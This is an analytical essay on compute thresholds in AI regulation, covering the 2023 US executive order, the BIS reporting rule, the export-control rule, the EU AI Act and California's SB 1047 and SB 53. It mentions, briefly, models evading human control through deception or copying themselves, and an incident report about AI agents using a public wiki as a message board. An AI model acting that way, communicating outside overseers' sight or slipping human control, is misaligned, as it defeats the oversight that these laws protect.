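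### Which risks the thresholds are for

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that many of these counterexamples are irrelevant, because the thresholds are meant only for large-scale harm from the most capable general models. The EU's code of practice describes systemic risk in similar terms. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025) lists the code's categories as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

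The reply is convincing for Stable Diffusion, because a law against abusive images can apply to any model, and a compute threshold low enough to cover image generators would also cover many harmless models. The reply also works for most of the other harms that Cohere says thresholds overlook, such as false statements, bias and toxic language, though other laws would then have to deal with them.

The reply is much weaker for biology. A pandemic is the kind of large-scale harm the thresholds are supposed to help prevent, and a specialised tool that cost $10,000 to train might contribute to one. Excluding such tools because they lack general capability makes the threshold more coherent but leaves part of the danger to other laws, which may not exist.

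## A threshold that triggers reporting: the 2023 US executive order

The first US compute threshold required only reports to the government, which limited the harm a crude proxy could do. President Biden set it in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring the reports.

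### What developers had to report

The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

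The order paired this definition with a compute threshold. Commerce was to write technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until it did, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Integer operations (those on whole numbers) counted too, so a developer could not lower the total by switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic.

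Companies above the threshold had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected those weights. Finally, they had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's flaws, and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

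The order also required Commerce to propose rules making cloud companies report any foreign customer who used their machines for a training run above 10^26 operations. The government could then learn of a run from someone other than the developer, but only when the customer was foreign.

### The threshold for computing clusters

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whatever they used it for. The order covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second for AI training, housed in a single data centre and connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition matters because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, so poorly connected machines are much less useful for training.

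The two thresholds are related by simple division:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at the 40 percent of peak speed that Clark assumed, would need about a month to train a model that had to be reported. The cluster would contain roughly 50,000 H100 chips, counting their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 22,000 of the newer B200s.

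A smaller cluster could still train such a model by running for longer. Clark's example of 20,000 H100s reaches only about 40 percent of the cluster threshold, yet it would perform 10^26 operations in around ten weeks. The cluster rule therefore served as a register of the largest facilities, but not of every place where a reportable model might be in training.

### Why 10^26

The White House gave no reason in the order for choosing 10^26. The best clue is Commerce's statement in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If that was true, it was almost certainly also true when the order was issued eleven months earlier, since the largest models were smaller then. Even Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, was well below the threshold.

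Officials probably wanted to exempt existing models and receive reports on the next generation. This is an inference from where they set the threshold, though it fits the order's emphasis on planned training. Neither the order nor Commerce's later proposal links 10^26 operations to any particular dangerous ability.

If the threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models, its timing was about right. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported, the successor to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have exceeded 10^26 operations about eight months later, in spring 2025. President Trump had revoked the order by then.

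### The proposed rule and the revocation

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, began with a one-off mandatory survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, it sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

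| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |
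| Timing of reports | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

"Without sparsity" excludes the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for calculations where the chip can skip many zeros. Dropping the single-site condition meant that clusters spread across several buildings also counted, provided the links between the buildings were fast enough.

Each quarter, a company would email BIS to say whether it had carried out, or planned within six months, any activity above the thresholds. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to supply anything missing from its answers and seven days to clarify them. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop notifying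 BIS.

The proposed rule did not make clear whether operations from separate stages of training should be added together. The order applied to a model's training as a whole, but the proposed rule applied to a "training run". If a developer pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later added 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the threshold, but neither stage would on its own. The proposed definition of training included both pre-training and fine-tuning, which suggests that BIS meant to add them together.

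BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all well-resourced technology companies, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. The burden was small, but the choice of metric drew criticism. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

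Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, listed it as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which was based on a copy from that November. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The reporting duty had rested on a president's instruction to Commerce, so his successor could end it without Congress's approval.

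### What reporting could and could not do

The main benefit of such a system is early warning. Officials would have known up to six months ahead that a company planned an unusually large training run, and they could have asked, before the model existed, how the company would protect its weights. They would also have seen test results from several competing companies and could have compared them, which no single developer could do.

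False positives do little harm under a reporting duty. Officials could use the reports as evidence of what models of a given size can do and improve the threshold accordingly, although they would learn little about models below it.

The threshold's failure to cover some models is harder to defend. It would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models unless Commerce had lowered it. The cluster threshold might have helped, because under the proposed rule a company that notified BIS only because of its cluster would still have received questions about its dual-use foundation models. The rule defined these models by their abilities, with no minimum compute. But BIS wrote elsewhere in the proposal that it meant to cover only models that met the technical conditions, so a company could have disputed such questions.

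Even for models above the threshold, the government would only have received information. Section 4.2 did not let Commerce delay a release or order better security. Until the testing guidance existed, companies had to share only the results of any red-teaming they had done on the listed dangers, so a company that tested little had few results to share. The reports were confidential, which protected trade secrets but prevented outside researchers from checking them. For the same reason, nobody outside government can tell whether the 2024 survey changed any official decision.

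### The objection to using the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to ensure that American industry could supply the country's defence. The Act lets the president, among other things, demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study whether industry can support national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long used this power to survey industrial sectors about their staff, supply chains and finances.

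Commerce argued that AI was becoming part of this industrial base. Makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models, and dual-use foundation models could improve their products further. The government therefore needed to know who was building such models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. Commerce added that enemies might use the models too, so the government needed to know what dangerous abilities the models had to decide whether to invest in countermeasures.

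Critics see a mismatch between this law and the order's aims. According to a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, concerns about broad social harms, such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, drove the order, but its testing and reporting duties rested on a Cold War law about national defence. If a president could use that law to regulate any technology with some military value, it would cover much of the economy.

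The objection is stronger against the order as a whole than against section 4.2, which did not cover discrimination or jobs. Its questions about weapons and hacking are easier to connect to defence, especially as the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security. Commerce's case is weakest where it treats the models as threats, because a model's ability to copy itself has little bearing on whether industry can supply the armed forces. A permanent quarterly reporting duty also goes further than an occasional survey.

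No court appears to have ruled on the question before the revocation. Commerce could not have counted on judges to defer to its reading of the Act, because the Supreme Court ended such deference for ambiguous statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024). It had a reasonable case for collecting information, which the Act expressly allows, but the same provision would have been a poor basis for licensing models. Just Security, a legal publication, similarly argued in discussing the voluntary framework in a June 2026 executive order that a mandatory permit system would need clear support in a statute.

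### The same number in export control

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also created a worldwide licence requirement for exporting the weights of certain closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private. BIS again used 10^26 as the threshold, this time to determine which models needed a licence.

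*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, explains how the requirement worked. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could send controlled weights to most of the world without a licence if the weights stayed in a facility that met set security standards. Applications to send them to China, Russia and about twenty other countries faced a presumption of denial. BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained in other countries if the developer had used chips under US export controls.

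Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. That is a reason to measure compute, but it does not explain the choice of 10^26. Crossing the threshold now had much heavier consequences than under the 2023 order. A false positive could stop a company from running its model on servers in another country, while a capable model below the threshold could be exported anywhere. Heim and Koessler advise setting higher thresholds for stricter duties, which would suggest a higher threshold for export control than for reporting.

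BIS exempted weights that a developer had already published from the rule, since controlling the export of something anyone can download would achieve little. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without any change to the compute threshold.

Developers never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to apply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The bureau said the rule burdened American companies and offended the dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. The announcement did not criticise the compute threshold.

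A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and a year later the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to pursue violations. In June 2026 Commerce went beyond the rule's approach by claiming control over AI models themselves and treating access to a model as an export. Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), called both steps novel. BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule only on 19 November 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule on chips and data centres.

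## A threshold that creates a presumption: the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 operations creates a rebuttable presumption of systemic risk, which holds unless the developer shows it to be wrong. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk. The Commission can therefore correct both false positives and false negatives, but only if it has the time and staff to do so.

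### How 10^25 entered the Act

The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law. In June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Parliament voted to put duties on all foundation models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

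In December 2023, the negotiators compromised on two tiers, separated by a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Developers of all general-purpose models would have fairly light duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk would have heavier ones, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

The EU did not publish a derivation of the number, which was probably based on the size of the best models at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the Commission said at the time that the threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By contrast, the American order, issued less than six weeks earlier, had set its threshold above virtually every existing model.

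Lawmakers also expected the threshold to change. In Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, they called it an initial threshold and described compute as only one of the relevant approximations for capability. They wanted the Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improved, and to add benchmarks.

### High-impact capabilities

The legal test is about capability. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 operations in training is evidence that a model has them.

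This definition is relative, and the European Commission confirms in its 2025 guidelines that it does not mean a fixed level of ability. A model that led the field in 2023 could therefore fall out of the category without changing. That makes sense if the main worry is new abilities that nobody has studied, but less so for a danger such as practical help with making a pathogen, which is just as useful to an attacker after a better model appears.

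A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that matched the best models would meet the legal test despite being below the threshold. But according to the guidelines, its developer would have no duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to find the model on its own. Until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, developers must notify it only if they train a model with more than 10^25 operations or make a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

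### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pre-training begins, so a company that plans a run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations should notify before it has a model. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

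A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting. The Commission treats all of the provider's work on a model from the start of pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. If a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2 × 10^24 more in reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission. This is much clearer than the proposed American rule, which left some doubt about whether to add the stages together.

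The provider can contest the presumption in the notification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof. Under the guidelines, providers should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and are strongly advised to add details of its architecture, data and training methods. The Commission then compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time, taking into account how far it exceeds 10^25 operations.

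A developer that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 should have a strong case for an exemption if the model scores well behind the leaders on every major benchmark, because the Act presumes that the model's capabilities match theirs. A developer with a highly capable model has a much weaker case, even if its safeguards are excellent. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because the risks remain and someone must keep assessing and reducing them. If it did, a company could use its existing safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them.

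Contesting the presumption does not suspend the provider's duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. A small company that wins may therefore have already paid for most of the compliance work. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice must settle their safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

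The procedure also works poorly for ageing models. A provider presents its arguments with the notification, when the model is new and most likely to be among the best. Article 52 has no express procedure for a provider to argue later that newer models have overtaken its own. It allows later reassessment only for models that the Commission itself designated.

### Designation below the threshold

Designation is the Act's answer to false negatives. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. It judges the model by the criteria in Annex XIII:

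- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- benchmark results, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the Union
- the number of registered end users.

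The Annex has no cut-offs apart from the figure for business users, and it gives no rule for weighing the criteria against each other. This lets the Commission respond to a kind of model that nobody foresaw in 2023. It also makes designation hard for a developer to predict, and a company that disagreed with a designation could challenge it in the EU courts.

The Commission can also designate a model when its provider should have notified and did not. The timing of the duties then differs:

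| Route to systemic-risk status | When the duties begin | Procedure for the provider under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | When the model meets the condition | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| Designation under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months, with new reasons |
| Designation after a missed notification | Backdated to when the model met the condition | None specified |

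A provider that fails to notify the Commission also risks a fine. The Commission must publish a current list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but it does not appear to have published one by December 2026. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell how many providers have notified the Commission, or whether it has ever accepted an argument against the presumption.

### The 2025 guidelines

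The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. For the guidelines, it drew on six expert reports that its research centre, the JRC (2025), had commissioned, including the study of compute thresholds by Erben, Negele and colleagues.

The guidelines' lower indicator of 10^23 operations comes from another recital, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data count as general-purpose. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, and chose 10^23 as typical. It had proposed a lower figure in the public consultation, but dropped the smallest examples because universities and non-profit groups had trained them only for research. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and has promised to keep looking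 for other criteria that small companies could apply easily.

For the 10^23 indicator, a developer counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer uses the wider cumulative count, which includes generating private synthetic data.

Suppose a company trains a small model on a trillion tokens written by Llama 3.1 405B and keeps the data private. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter:

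2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The company must add these 8.1 × 10^23 operations to the small model's cumulative total. It can leave out the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that trained Llama itself, nearly fifty times as many. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the company could leave out the 8.1 × 10^23 too, because the Commission accepts that such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Developers may also exclude the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

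Merging models has the opposite effect. A developer who averages the parameters of two separately trained models must count the training of both. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each would produce one with a count of 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold, although the averaging takes almost no computation and may add little ability. The right to contest the presumption matters most in cases like this, where the count is correct but is a poor guide to what the model can do.

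### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies build on models that others have trained, and the Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission again uses a compute threshold, under which a company becomes the provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission takes this much compute as a sign that the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly.

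For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is:

(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

At the bulk prices Clark assumed in 2024, that would cost about $9 million. A bank that fine-tunes Llama on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold, and does not become a provider. A company that continued training on six trillion tokens would use about 1.5 × 10^25 operations and would become a provider. Because the original model already has systemic risk, the modified one would too, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

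A modifier that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

| Original model | Modifier becomes the provider above |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Other general-purpose model trained with 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 |

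The substitute is stricter for companies that modify a model well above the threshold, so they have a reason to estimate the total if they can.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It chose a relative limit because adding the same data to a larger model takes more computation, so a fixed limit would have been stricter for those who modify large models. It also reasons that an original provider cannot foresee how such extensive retraining will change the risks. This implies that the original provider's risk assessment should account for smaller modifications. That is a demanding expectation for providers of open models, because a little fine-tuning can remove safeguards.

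The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. But the second company used only 22 percent of the original compute, so it does not become the provider, and the first company did not make the change. The same problem can arise for any model originally trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The one-third figure is only an indication, however, and the Commission could still argue that a particular modification was significant.

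### The dispute over raising the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the law grants it. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act, but it can take effect without their vote. Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt one when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but leaves the Commission to judge when that is.

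In July 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) for MLex, a regulatory news service. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped lead the drafting of the code of practice, also supported an upward revision, along with a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

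In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They wrote that the threshold may have been suitable when it applied to a handful of models, but that it could soon cover many that were no longer among the most advanced. They suggested raising it, adding measures other than compute, or giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption. They said the Commission could also announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

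Their figure is for providers, which should grow in number more slowly than models above the threshold. But the chairs' main concern is still valid, because a code written for the richest laboratories may be poorly suited to a much smaller company.

In early 2026 the Commission set its priorities for the rules that supplement the Act. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that an internal document gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. LexisNexis' summary of the same document, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), lists a review of the compute threshold among the high priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of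 models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cobalt, it postponed several deadlines, including those for high-risk AI systems. It did not change the compute threshold. The Commission's consolidated text labels the passages that the Omnibus changed, and Articles 51 and 52 have no such label. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act since then, so the threshold in December 2026 is still 10^25.

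The case for a higher threshold has also weakened. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a tenfold increase would have removed the presumption from some of the most capable models. The Commission could still have designated them, but only one at a time, and it had given low priority to work on the criteria. A quicker way to contest the presumption would help companies with weaker models without exempting the leading ones, so it looks like the safer of the chairs' proposals, though it would need more staff.

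### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which gives Meta three years from the release of Llama 3.1 405B.

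The Commission's AI Office, which does this work, had 36 people in its evaluation unit when the enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's chairs had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

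More than 30 providers received requests, but accounts differ on who they were. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, and that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. The Commission has not published the full list. It is also unclear from the total how many companies exceed 10^25 operations, because providers of smaller general-purpose models have duties too.

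On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but would not say when. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their advanced models under control and warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that a structured dialogue normally comes before a recall order, and that the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider or recalled any model under these powers.

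Critics consider this too slow. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, writes that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like. The newsletter also cites a New York Times report that it is unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

The Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exemption is a problem for any trigger based on training compute, since one of compute's main advantages is that developers know it early. A company may have to notify the Commission before training a model, yet be able to argue during testing that the duties to control its risks do not yet apply. 虎嗅网 calls this a structural gap.

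The guidelines treat all of a provider's work after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If an experimental model comes from the same run as a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission can therefore argue that the duties cover both. The argument would be much weaker for an entirely new model that the developer had never released, however much compute it had used for training.

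## A threshold that defines who is regulated: California, New York and Congress

Several US states use training compute to define which developers a law covers. California's SB 53 imposes duties on any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company cannot avoid these duties by showing that its model is harmless, as it could in the EU, and state officials cannot extend them to a dangerous model trained with less compute. Lawmakers therefore have to get the definition right in advance. Their bills have moved from using compute alone to combining it with the developer's size, which spares smaller companies but still doesn't cover capable models below the threshold.

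### SB 1047: compute and training cost

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and made them liable for penalties if those models caused serious harm. The version the legislature passed in August covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began.

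The first draft had no cost test. It also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, that clause would have applied to models trained with less and less compute, including some built by small companies. Wiener dropped the clause and added the $100 million test to reassure start-ups.

The cost test has the opposite effect, because it raises the effective threshold as computing gets cheaper. On Clark's 2024 assumptions, 10^26 operations cost $69 million, so a training run would have reached $100 million only at about 1.45 × 10^26 operations. At 2026 contract prices for B200 chips, $100 million buys between 1.9 × 10^26 and 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The bill used average market prices, which are higher than the largest developers pay, so its effective threshold would have been lower than this but would still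 have risen over time.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, summarises both tests, though it mistakenly describes the first as operations per second. It adds that SB 1047 also based its fines on training cost, with a maximum of 10 percent of the developer's compute spending on the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a $100 million model, the maximum first fine would have been $10 million. Falling chip prices would have reduced the fine for a model of any given size.

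SB 1047 had a separate rule for companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model. The fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Clark's prices, that much computation costs about $21 million, so fine-tuning that met the compute test would usually have met the cost test too. Otherwise, the result was a derivative of the original model, and the original developer still had to take reasonable care that it did not cause a catastrophe. Developers of open models objected strongly, because anyone can remove a model's safeguards with far less computation than the threshold.

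The European Commission later chose a relative limit for the same problem, one third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 3.3 × 10^25, close to the Californian bill's limit of 3 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27, the European limit is ten times higher, but the Californian one would have stayed the same unless regulators changed it. The bill allowed them to do so from 2027, under a new Board of Frontier Models.

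### Governor Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether it worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

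Wiener replied that the message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said it was absurd to suggest that the bill wasn't based on evidence when leading AI researchers had helped write it.

Newsom was right that a small model can be dangerous. RoseTTAFold, the protein tool that cost about $10,000 to train, is far below any threshold in the bill. This is a reason to add rules for such tools, but it does not justify leaving the largest models without any. Extending SB 1047 to every small model would also have put a much heavier burden on the industry Newsom wanted to protect.

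His objection about use, which Cohere also raised, fits some harms better than others. SB 1047 dealt mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers, where the person causing the harm would not be using the model in a setting a regulator had approved. Rules that apply only once a model is in use would also come too late to protect its weights from theft during training.

A year after the veto, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. His objections to using compute therefore cannot have been decisive. SB 53 differs from the vetoed bill much more in its obligations than in its threshold. It mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents, and it does not prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

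### SB 53: compute and revenue

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the text of the law on the legal website CounselStack, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition does not mention synthetic data, whereas the EU counts the compute used to generate such data if the data stay private.

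A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train such a model, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to exceed the threshold. Because intent counts, the law can apply before the model exists. Only the person's own computing power counts, which protects companies that build on other people's models. If a start-up fine-tunes an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the result may be a frontier model, but the start-up does not become a frontier developer because it has used only a tiny part of the total.

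The same wording leaves a gap when two companies share the work. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used more than 10^26. On the most natural reading, the model is a frontier model but neither company is a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule has a similar gap just below its threshold.

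A large frontier developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Including affiliates prevents a wealthy company from escaping the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing stays in the lighter tier.

The bill began with a single tier. Compute alone determined who was covered in the version of 8 July 2025, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). The committee added a revenue test of $100 million that month to avoid overburdening small start-ups. The September amendments, which the committee describes as a response to the bill's opponents, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

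| Version of SB 53 | Who has the main duties | Which of their models count | Who can change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Developers with at least one model above 10^26 | All foundation models | Attorney General, from 2027 |
| Committee amendments, July 2025 | The same, with over $100 million in annual revenue | All foundation models | Attorney General, from 2027 |
| September 2025, as enacted | The same, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Only models above 10^26 | Legislature, with annual advice |

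The third column shows what looks like the most important change. In July, the duties of a company that met the threshold applied to all its foundation models, whatever their size. The company could leave a model out of its safety plan if it explained why the model posed no material catastrophic risk, but it still had to publish a report when it released that model. The enacted law applies the compute test twice, first to the company and then to each model.

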